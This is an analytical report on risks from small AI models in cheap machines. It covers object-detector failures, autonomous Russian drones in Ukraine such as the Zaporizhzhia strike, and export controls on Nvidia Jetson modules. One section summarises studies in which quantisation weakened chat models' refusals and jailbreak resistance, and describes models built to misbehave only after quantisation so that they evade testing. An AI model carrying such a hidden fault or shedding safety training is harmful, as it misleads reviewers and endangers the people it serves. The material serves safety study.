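The COCO benchmark counts an object as small if it covers fewer than 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose a drone's camera has an 80-degree view and its images are shrunk to 640 pixels across. A truck seven metres long and three metres high, seen side-on, then counts as small beyond about 55 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers those last 55 metres in under three seconds, so for most of its approach it relies on the detector at the object sizes where detection is weakest. A camera with a narrower view helps, but it captures less of the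 drone's surroundings.

Unfamiliar scenes cause a different kind of error. Training rewards a model for using any feature that separates trucks from other things in the training pictures. If most of those pictures show trucks on roads in daylight, the model may rely on the road surface or the shadow under the chassis. Neither cue is visible when a truck is photographed from above in snow. The model also has no class for kinds of objects that were not in its training data. It can assign such an object to one of its existing classes, sometimes with high confidence, or fail to detect it.

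Miller and Lohn cite a test in which models did 40 to 45% worse on more realistic images than on other benchmarks. The test appears to date from 2019 and measured whether a model could name an object, which is easier than finding it in a wider scene. The result is evidence that a model can do much worse on realistic images than on a benchmark, but image models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is too old to use as an estimate for a detector sold in 2026.

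Carnegie describes the same problem in today's driverless cars. Cars from Waymo and Tesla keep to roads that their companies have checked and carry far more sensors and computing power than a small drone, yet they still have trouble with some weather and unexpected obstacles. A Waymo car in a difficult situation can also get instructions from a remote operator, but a drone that has lost its radio link cannot.

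An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Carnegie recounts how US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The camera's model had presumably learned from people walking normally. Armies also use plywood and inflatable copies of weapons, smokescreens, and cloaks that hide body heat from thermal cameras. Netting or welded-on armour can also change a real vehicle's outline enough to affect detection. These examples show that such tricks can work, but not how often. Some distinctions are hard for a detector even in a clear picture. A burnt-out tank looks a lot like a working one, and both sides may drive the same model of truck.

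The remedy is to train on more varied images, but these are often hard to get. Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. Carnegie says nothing comparable exists for unfamiliar battlefields. Civilian manufacturers can face the same shortage. The chief strategy officer of a company that builds uncrewed ships told Carnegie that these vessels still spot whales and dolphins less well than people do because there is so little training footage. New data can also introduce faults. Carnegie mentions driving models that were trained on crash data and then swerved so violently to avoid accidents that they caused more of them.

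Field conditions affect the computer as well as the picture. Miller and Lohn note that extreme temperatures can make processors malfunction or wear out. Milder heat can slow them down. If a car's chip drops from 30 frames a second to 15, a car at 108 km/h travels two metres between frames instead of one, and the tracker has to match boxes that are twice as far apart. The car reacts later even though the model's score hasn't changed.

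### Refusals after quantisation

Chat models, unlike detectors, have safety training that teaches them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. As more robots and vehicles take spoken instructions, some makers will count these refusals among their safeguards. Recent experiments show that quantisation can weaken the refusals, strengthen them or leave them unchanged.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six language models in 51 combinations of model and number format. Developers often check a compressed model only for answer quality, and Kadadekar found that this check frequently missed a loss of safety. Eleven of the combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. In seven of those, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while answer quality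 held steady or rose. In 5-, 6- and 8-bit versions, refusals moved by less than 3 points.

The largest falls deserve some caution. The model whose refusal rate fell 68 points also gained 8 points on one quality measure. Rounding doesn't normally improve a model, so the gain may reflect a change in style or length. Kadadekar also used AI judges, with no human labels. By the main judge's count, the largest change was 57 points. A second AI judge relabelled more than 11,000 answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them, and none of the dangerous cases turned out to be safe.

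Kaya's study is smaller but more careful about cause. In one test, Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply and measured how often the model continued into harmful content. By an AI judge's count, the rate rose from 18% for the original Qwen2.5-3B to 24% for its 4-bit version. In Kaya's own hand labels, the increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. In another test, models received 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 35% of them, compared with 45% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

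| Study | Model and format | Change after quantisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B, 4-bit GPTQ | 68 points fewer refusals |
| Kadadekar | Phi-2, 4-bit GPTQ | 55 points fewer refusals |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit AWQ | 23 points fewer refusals |
| Kadadekar | Mistral 7B, 4-bit GPTQ | 12 points fewer refusals |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | 6 points more harmful continuations |
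| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 10 points fewer successful jailbreaks |
| Kaya | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | no significant change |
| Kaya | all three models, 8-bit | no significant change |

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have done this, rerunning the tests with the rounding errors shuffled among the parameters and with random errors. These shifted the models by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the shift, and halving them gave Llama a drop of 5.8 points, a little over half the full effect. The change therefore depends on exactly how the software rounded that model.

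*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) claims more broadly that ordinary noise or hardware faults may be enough to degrade a model's safety behaviour. Kaya's random errors did change behaviour, but they were about as likely to make a model stricter as more permissive.

This also helps explain why earlier studies disagree. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work in which moderate 4-bit compression preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness, and Kaya mentions an audit of 66 quantised versions that found no method consistently safest. The two newer studies don't fully agree either. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused far fewer harmful requests, while Kaya's 4-bit versions of the same model showed no such weakening. The two studies used different prompts and made their compressed versions separately, so knowing the model and the method isn't enough to predict the result.

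The studies agree that 8-bit versions are fairly safe, and that one 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, usually changes refusals very little. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions after direct safety tests. Kaya advises comparing every compressed version with its original, which a compliant maker can do. A hostile maker doesn't need rounding errors to weaken a model's safeguards, because anyone who holds the model's parameters can remove its safety training directly.

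Neither study covers pruning or robot-control models. A robot-control model produces movements, so its equivalent of a refusal might be to stop when a hand enters the work area. The studies' percentages may not apply to these models, but quality checks would probably fail in the same way Kadadekar's did. A robot could keep its score for picking up cups while becoming worse at stopping.

### Faults that appear only after quantisation

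The changes described so far are accidental, but Kaya and Kadadekar both cite experiments in which researchers deliberately built a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantised. A reviewer who tests only the original will find nothing wrong, however many tests they run, because the fault isn't active yet. An honest company may then activate the fault by compressing the model, without knowing it.

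This matters because many makers start from a free model that someone else trained. Tzoumas argues that the worst case for a government is a compromised model that passes its tests, and that a compromised foundation model (a large general model that others adapt) can't simply be patched. Testing the installed model closes this gap, but it can't rule out a fault that appears only under some other rare condition.

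### The same mistake in every machine

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but a thousand cars running the same model make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions. Suppose two fleets each have a thousand cars, and each car fails to recognise a hazard on 1% of days. In the first fleet the failures are independent, so about ten cars fail on a typical day. In the second, every failure is caused by a type of low winter sun that occurs one day in a hundred, so all thousand cars fail on that day and none fail on the other 99. Both fleets have the same long-run failure rate, but the second could injure enough people in one morning to overwhelm a city's hospitals.

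The same problem undermines backups inside a single machine. If each of two detectors fails with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their failures, then:

*chance that both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

With *p* at 1% and no correlation, both fail once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail about once in 200, or fifty times as often. Miller and Lohn describe Tesla's driving computer, which has two separate chips that can each run the AI. This protects the car if a chip breaks, but not if the model makes a mistake and both chips are running it on the same pictures.

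Buying from different makers may help less than it seems to. According to Sapkota and Karkee, many security camera products are based on YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, so cameras from rival brands can miss the same things. Tzoumas makes the same point about models that are derived from the same original and inherit its flaws. Compressing the models separately will make the brands differ on borderline cases, as it did with Kaya's chat models, but it's unlikely to remove a mistake the original model makes with confidence.

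One advantage of an identical fleet is that a maker that finds a fault can correct every machine with one update. But a bad update spreads just as widely, and updates cannot reach some devices in the field. In war, an enemy that finds a decoy that fools one drone can use it against every other drone that runs the same installed model.

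## What self-targeting drones have done in the war in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine widely use small vision models, mostly to help a pilot finish an attack. Some newer drones also choose their own targets, with no pilot involved after launch. Ukrainian officials say that one of these, a Russian aircraft with a Jetson module, killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. This is the best-documented case so far, although most of the evidence comes from one side.

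### Navigating, holding a target and choosing one

News reports use "AI drone" for aircraft that do very different things. Some use AI only to navigate, and a person still chooses the target. The software compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, so the drone can stay on course when jamming blocks GPS. Steckler (2026) notes in the Carnegie paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that this works best for aircraft that fly high and have plenty of satellite images to match against. It works less well in poor visibility or where the ground changes quickly.

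With other drones, a pilot picks a target on the video, and the software keeps steering towards it if the radio link drops. Soldiers call this final stretch of the flight the last mile. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the last mile was the only part of an attack in which either side had used machine vision at scale. Russia introduced machine vision with its Lancet-3 attack drone in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Steckler points out that American weapons have had similar functions for decades, but that the cost and scale have changed.

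A self-targeting drone also selects the object it attacks. People decide where to send it and which kinds of object it learns to recognise, but nobody picks the particular truck or fuel tank. This requires little change to the software, because the same detector and tracker can follow an object whether a person or the drone selected it. The change matters much more to people on the ground, because a pilot who sees a child beside the truck can still turn the drone away.

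| Function | What people decide | What the software does | Use in the war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigating without GPS | The destination and the target | Matches camera images to stored terrain | Both sides |
| Holding a target | The exact object | Keeps steering towards it if the link fails | Both sides, at scale |
| Choosing a target | The place, and the kinds of object to look for | Picks the object and attacks it | Tests by both sides |

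These functions fail in different ways. A navigation error can send a drone into a wall. A drone that loses track of its target may hit whatever is next to it, and one that selects the wrong target may attack a bus it has misidentified as a military truck.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The Molniya is a small fixed-wing attack drone built from plywood and simple parts. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) gives its range as up to 40 km and counts it among the cheapest weapons Russia has. The standard version needs an operator and a radio link. The AI version has a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna.

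Kramer (2026) reported the 6 July attack in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times, 24 August). Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone was one of about six flying together, and none was transmitting.

According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone failed to get around an apartment building on its way to the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

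This account comes from Ukrainian military officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They say the Jetson Orin module was not encrypted, so they could read its terrain images for navigation and the code showing which kinds of object, including propane tanks, the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that this was true of modules from both the attack and intact test drones.

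The claim that the drone chose its own target is an inference. DroneXL notes that a missing antenna doesn't prove it, because a drone without a radio link can fly to fixed coordinates on a simple autopilot. DroneXL adds that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but the module could be there just to navigate by camera. The target-recognition code is stronger evidence. Without a radio link, a pilot could not have picked an object from live video, so the code makes most sense if the drone was meant to pick one itself. Still, the code shows only what the software could do, and confirming that the drone chose its own target on 6 July would require a log of what it selected.

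Outsiders have confirmed only the hardware in two drones similar to the one that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the debris of two Molniyas that had failed to detonate. The reporters photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The claims about that drone and its code come from Ukrainian officials, who have access to the wreckage but also an interest in the case. Neither Meduza nor The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) includes any Russian comment.

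If the account is right, the three victims died because the drone could not get past a building, not because the software had chosen them as targets. A more accurate detector would not have saved them. A pilot might have steered around the building or broken off the attack, though piloted drones also hit walls. People also put civilians in danger by deciding to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city.

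### Whether it was the first

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians. Ruberry (2026) reports more broadly in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

Reports about an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, cast doubt on the broader version. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gathers Ukrainian news reports from September 2025 that V2Us had attacked groups of people, including at a market. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Bondar's narrower claim may still hold, because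 the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary that names no victims, and the casualties CSIS mentions may have been wounded rather than killed.

Expert opinion has changed quickly. In an interview with GZERO Media about her March 2025 report on Ukraine, Bondar said that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield there (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

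### The Russian test campaign

The July strike was one of a series of tests. DroneXL says Russia had tested self-targeting on the V2U for several months before it began flying AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026. On some of those V2U flights, a person picked the target and the software handled only the final approach. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer had hit a Ukrainian facility.

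Local air defence officials told Kramer that the tests had concentrated on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations and on military recruitment centres. They don't know why Russia chose these targets. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them.

It's hard to tell how much of the damage self-targeting drones caused. The city's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July and killed four people, DroneXL reports, but those totals don't separate AI-guided drones from piloted ones. The four deaths probably include the three on 6 July.

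Ukraine announced its first confirmed interception of an AI Molniya a few days after the strike. The drone had no link to jam, so crews brought it down with interceptor drones. Euromaidan Press adds that the Molniya carried a separate circuit meant to blow it up if anyone opened its cover. That makes it dangerous to collect the kind of evidence the Zaporizhzhia account depends on.

### Jetson modules in other weapons

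DroneXL counts the Molniya as the fourth Russian weapon family in which Ukrainian investigators have found a Jetson Orin. The evidence of what the module does is much stronger for some of these weapons than for others.

| Weapon | Type | Evidence beyond the module itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V2U | Attack drone | No parts for operator control; observers saw it select targets |
| Shahed MS001 | Version of a long-range attack drone | Little public evidence of target choice |
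| S-71M Monochrome | Air-launched cruise missile | Ukrainian intelligence says AI use is possible |
| Molniya | Small, cheap attack drone | No control antenna; code listing types of target |

CSIS makes the strongest case that the V2U is autonomous. It cites Ukrainian technical analysis that found no components for operator control. It also cites reports that the drones flew where jamming was heavy, selected targets independently, and used painted markings to recognise one another and act as a group. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, but describes it as independent in a narrow task, well short of autonomy across a whole operation.

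A Jetson module on a drone is weak evidence that the drone is fully automated. The Shahed MS001 carried one before the Molniya did, yet Beskrestnov said in July that full AI automation of Shaheds was still "only a matter of time" (NV, *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026).

Reports also differ over the S-71M. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile, while BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026) says the missile can circle over an area, then recognise and select targets itself. The intelligence agency's wording is safer because a cruise missile could use the same computer to navigate. According to The Insider, the module was made in March 2025, so it reached Russia well after Western export restrictions began.

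The agency's public database lists a wider range of weapons. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, searched the version of 13 November 2026 and found nine records of Nvidia components among 6,377 component records. They came from seven kinds of weapon, including the Lancet and Zala's reconnaissance drones. The nine records are catalogue entries, so they don't show how many modules Russia has used.

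### Ukrainian and allied drones

Ukraine has put most of its effort into guidance that keeps a drone on a target its pilot has chosen. Steckler reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance modules for about $300 per drone. He also cites the best-known estimate of how well such guidance works. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%.

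The effect on cost is large. Suppose a drone costs $500 and 15% of them reach the target. The army then spends about $3,300 for each one that arrives. With a $300 module and a 75% arrival rate, it spends about $1,070:

*cost per arrival = (price of drone + price of module) ÷ share that arrive*

At those rates the module pays for itself on any drone that costs more than $75. But a drone that arrives may still miss its target, and Steckler says the precision of these strikes remains low. The estimate is also for drones with human pilots, so it is not evidence that self-targeting works.

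Ukraine uses similar technology for defence. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Ukrainian interceptors were homing in on Shahed drones autonomously. According to NV, the operator sees the targets moving in real time, selects one and orders the drone to engage, and the drone carries out the rest of the interception itself. Mistakes are less dangerous here than in a city street because the target is an uncrewed aircraft, although falling debris can still hurt people.

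Ukraine said the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find and strike their targets after losing signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Fedorov described a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio connection. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

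Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked Russian soldiers. Its source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. If he is right, self-targeting drones killed soldiers two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, and Ukraine used them first.

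The evidence is thin, though. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that there was no live video of what the drones attacked, according to AI Directory. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead soldiers in the area, and the team concluded that the test drones had killed them, but on a heavily contested front something else could have killed them. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal says that, officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. Fedorov's account of the Crimean tests fits that position only if testing a weapon in real strikes doesn't count as fielding it.

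Companies in allied countries are building such systems too. Steckler says that firms owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, make interceptors and attack drones that have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine and use AI for much the same jobs as Ukrainian drones do. In September 2026, *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) reported on a Swedish start-up's strike drone that picks and bombs targets with no human input and no outside communications. It runs a small AI model on the Orin Nano, the entry-level Jetson. The drone is evidence that a start-up in a country at peace can build such a weapon using a module from the same family as those in the Russian drones.

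### How far the risk has shifted to small models

These cases support the broader claim that the danger from AI is moving from large models in data centres to small ones in cheap machines. The low cost of the hardware is a good reason to believe this. A Jetson Orin module sells for a few hundred dollars, and some makers use cheaper computers. *Ukrainian Drones*, a New York Times Magazine article, says that Ukrainian drones with autonomous functions often run on off-the-shelf computers such as the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist board.

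Beskrestnov says that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month and that AI versions have appeared on all fronts, usually running YOLOv5, a free detector several years old. He did not say how many have AI. Euromaidan Press says Russia launches up to ten Molniyas a day on the Zaporizhzhia front, or at most about 300 a month. Either Russia launches far more of them on other fronts or one of the figures is wrong.

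Self-targeting drones can work without any network, which may be the most important change. They resist jamming, so defenders have to shoot down each one instead of disabling many with one jammer. They also don't need a pilot near the front, and Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets. Drones can also get past jamming without AI. A growing number trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and Beskrestnov says Russia is already testing a fibre-optic Molniya.

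Most of the killing still involves pilots. Fedorov says that Ukrainian drones cause about 95% of Russian casualties along the front, though he has long campaigned for drones and the figure may be too high. Steckler finds that most of the small quadcopters both sides build in the millions are only as effective as the person flying them. He also writes that all uncrewed systems still need at least one pilot. The evidence on the V2U and the AI Molniya contradicts this, but it fairly describes nearly every other drone in the war.

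Accuracy is a second limit. Kramer writes that self-targeting drones can hunt for objects with greater precision than a human pilot, while Steckler reports low precision even when a pilot has chosen the target. Choosing the right target is a separate problem from steering precisely towards it, and Steckler lists telling a combatant from a civilian among the abilities that still need more sophisticated models than small drones can carry. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes. Cooperation between drones is even less advanced. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, which would profit from enthusiasm about swarms, called the state of swarming "overstated".

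Some experts told Kramer that AI could make weapons safer, because an armed drone that checks its target before striking should do less harm than an artillery shell, which can't. That could be true of a drone sent against a tank in open country. The Zaporizhzhia tests offer little support for it, because Russia sent the drones to civilian sites.

Large models also remain important in war. Steckler describes Maven, a US military targeting system that originally relied on computer vision. An official at the US agency for satellite imagery said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, raised it to 5,000. The US struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war in Iran. The faster processing means that small models have added a risk without replacing the risk from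 large models, though it doesn't mean that AI caused those strikes.

So far, the spread of cheap piloted drones has changed the war far more than self-targeting has. That could change quickly, because Russia wouldn't need a new aircraft. According to CSIS, civilian engineers and volunteers started the Molniya at "garage" level, and the state paid for mass production once the design had worked in combat. If the AI version follows the same path, putting a $300 computer in each of 30,000 drones a month would cost about $9 million a month. A state at war can afford that, so Russia may find it harder to obtain enough computers than to pay for them.

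## Why export controls mostly miss these chips

The United States requires export licences mainly for products whose performance passes a set figure, or because of who will receive a product or how the buyer will use it. The performance rule for AI chips covers none of the Jetson modules that Nvidia now sells. The sanctions on Russia cover all of them, but a seller can obey those sanctions only if it knows where a module is going. Russian buyers have found hundreds of companies that would supply them.

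### How the performance rule scores a chip

The performance rule is entry 3A090 in the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. In the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, the main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number*

Datasheets usually count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so multiplying the advertised TOPS by the bit length gives the same answer. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The exporter has to use the theoretical peak, even though a real network may keep only a third of the multipliers busy.

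The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the data-centre processor at the centre of the first controls in 2022, scores 4,992. But a limit on the total alone would be easy to get round, because a designer could split one big chip into several small ones and let the buyer wire them together. The bureau therefore also uses performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip can meet the entry's conditions in four ways:

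| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A note to the entry then exempts most of the edge hardware it would otherwise cover. The note excludes any chip that scores below 4,800, unless the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The exemption also applies to computers and other products that contain the chip. Since chips for robot and drone modules aren't designed or marketed for data centres, the entry covers them only if they score 4,800 or more.

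The government has since changed how it licenses some of the chips above these thresholds. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base* mentions a process for licensing powerful AI chips to China, which came shortly before a January 2026 drone rule. This change does not affect chips that need no licence under the entry.

### What current modules score

The Jetson AGX Orin has a TPP of about 1,100. Nvidia advertises it at 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would give a TPP of 2,200, but that speed assumes a sparse network, in which the chip can skip zeros. The bureau counts only the speed on dense networks, which is about half the advertised one. The original Orin Nano, advertised at 40 trillion operations a second, would score 320 at its advertised speed but scores about 160 at its dense speed.

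| Chip or module | Advertised operations per second | TPP as advertised | TPP on dense networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RK3568 | 1 trillion, 8-bit | 8 | 8 |
| Mobileye EyeQ4 | 2.5 trillion, taken as 8-bit | 20 | 20 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 40 trillion, 8-bit | 320 | about 160 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 67 trillion, 8-bit | 536 | about 270 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 2 | 78 trillion, taken as 8-bit | 624 | about 310 |
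| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 trillion, 8-bit | 2,200 | about 1,100 |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 2,070 trillion, 4-bit | 8,280 | about 4,140 |

The Orin Nano 2 will be far below the threshold. The AGX Thor, the most powerful Jetson, comes close. Its advertised figure would put it far over, but on dense networks it scores 4,140, about 86% of the threshold. Thor also depends on the exemption for chips outside data centres. At that score, any chip smaller than about 700 square millimetres has a density above 5.92. Thor is almost certainly smaller than that, and so would fall under 3A090.a without the exemption.

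A successor only 16% faster would pass 4,800. Exporters might still be able to ship it without an individual licence, because the entry has two licence exceptions for chips that exceed that threshold but aren't meant for data centres.

The score is also a poor guide to what a module can do in a machine. Thor's score is 83% of an A100's, but it has less than a fifth of the memory bandwidth, so it generates text far more slowly. The small detector that a drone uses to follow a truck needs only about 0.3 trillion 8-bit operations a second, equivalent to a TPP of 2.4, or 1/2,000 of the threshold.

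### Why factories can wave mature-node chips through

A factory can't rely on what an unknown customer tells it about a chip. The bureau therefore requires factories and packaging companies to presume that certain logic chips they export are 3A090.a chips for data centres until they have good evidence that they aren't. The presumption covers chips made on a 16/14 nm process or smaller, or with non-planar transistors.

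If the bureau has approved or authorised the chip's designer, the designer's statement of the TPP and performance density is enough for the factory to clear the chip. Otherwise the factory, or an approved packaging company, can state that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate the number by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimetre. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

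A planar 28 nm chip never triggers the presumption, so the factory has nothing to rebut. The bureau counts only the area of non-planar chips when it calculates performance density, so a planar chip has none, and only the 4,800 threshold could cover it. Nvidia's Orin, at 8 nm, does trigger the presumption, but its transistor count of about 17 billion is low enough to overcome it, even if the designer were an unknown company.

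This makes sense given what the bureau wants to stop. A buyer would need 240 EyeQ4 chips, drawing about 720 watts in total, to reach a TPP of 4,800. Nobody would build an AI data centre that way. But a drone maker with one of these chips already has more computing power than a small detector needs.

### End-use controls and the rules for Russia

End-use controls apply regardless of a chip's performance score. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI wrote in 2026 that these "catch-all" rules usually require a licence even for a product that is on no control list if it is going into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. The same applies if the product has a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Russia can veto any such embargo against itself, so governments that want to cover Russian drones have to write their own rules.

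The US has several ways to restrict chips that fall below the performance threshold. Cremean (2026) describes how the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 built on the older catch-all powers. The government can require licences for particular uses and users, and it can put individual companies on its Entity List. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also claim authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US has required a licence to send Russia almost any computing hardware, and the EU has imposed similar bans. Selling a $249 Jetson kit to a Russian drone workshop without a licence is therefore illegal, even though the chip's score is a small fraction of the threshold.

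It is hard to prove who knew what. Suppose a distributor sells fifty modules to a robotics company in Dubai. The company resells them to a trader, who ships them to St Petersburg. The distributor has probably broken no rule unless it had reason to suspect where the modules would go. The trader has broken the rules, but may be out of reach or out of business by the time anyone finds a module in a crashed drone.

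### How Nvidia products reach Russia

The Finnish broadcaster Yle used customs data to measure this trade. RBC-Ukraine's December 2026 report on the investigation, *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, says that Russian companies had bought over €100 million of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion began. Most of the products were on US or EU sanctions lists. More than 300 companies supplied them, including firms in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most made only one delivery.

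Blacklists are much less useful against suppliers that deliver only once. According to UNN's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (2026), the US or EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of the companies. If most of them had already made their only delivery, the sanctions came too late to stop those deliveries, though they may have deterred other traders.

Some goods went through the EU itself. RBC-Ukraine reports that Luminor, a company in Vantaa, Finland, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive now faces a charge of violating those sanctions. A second Finnish company appears in the documents as a logistics intermediary for a shipment to Mayak from Türkiye. Its owner denies breaking sanctions and says EU customs authorities cleared all its shipments.

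Earlier records show a similar pattern. Jackson cites a 2024 Reuters report, based on data from the security nonprofit C4ADS, which found that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong companies in the last five months of 2023. The shipments included the Jetson TX2, an older module. Jackson notes that the records don't prove every shipment was illegal, or that Nvidia approved any of them.

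Modules can also arrive inside other products. Jackson says the V2U attack drone runs on the Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. A customs officer looking for Nvidia's name on the paperwork may not find it, and the Chinese company that sells the computer has its own customers and legal duties.

None of these totals counts Jetsons alone. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) converts Yle's figure into dollars and describes the goods as graphics processors, a much wider category than Jetsons. RBC-Ukraine also reports that a separate investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus found that shell companies had sent H100 and H200 processors to Russia through China. Both processors are far above the 4,800 performance threshold, so such a threshold doesn't prevent smuggling either.

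If Russia had spent the whole $108 million on $300 computers, it would have bought 360,000 of them in nearly five years. Putting one in each of 30,000 Molniyas a month would use that many in one year. This comparison is rough, because customs data misses undeclared goods and smugglers charge more than the list price. It suggests that sanctions can't keep Russia from building a few hundred self-targeting drones, but could hinder it from building hundreds of thousands with Nvidia modules. Russia could then turn to weaker Chinese boards, which are powerful enough to run a small detector.

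### Nvidia's position and what tracing achieves

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. In 2025, after reports of a Jetson in a Shahed drone, a spokesperson said the modules were consumer products for students, developers and start-ups and were "not available in Russia", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The spokesperson added that Nvidia would cut off any distributor it found violating export controls. In August 2026, responding to Ukraine's report of Jetson gear in a Russian S-71M missile, the company acknowledged that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels", according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*.

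Both statements may be true, but the second weakens the first. Nvidia can cut off a distributor, but it has no contract with somebody who sells a used module online. Yle asked Nvidia how it checks who ends up with its products, and UNN says the company did not answer the interview request.

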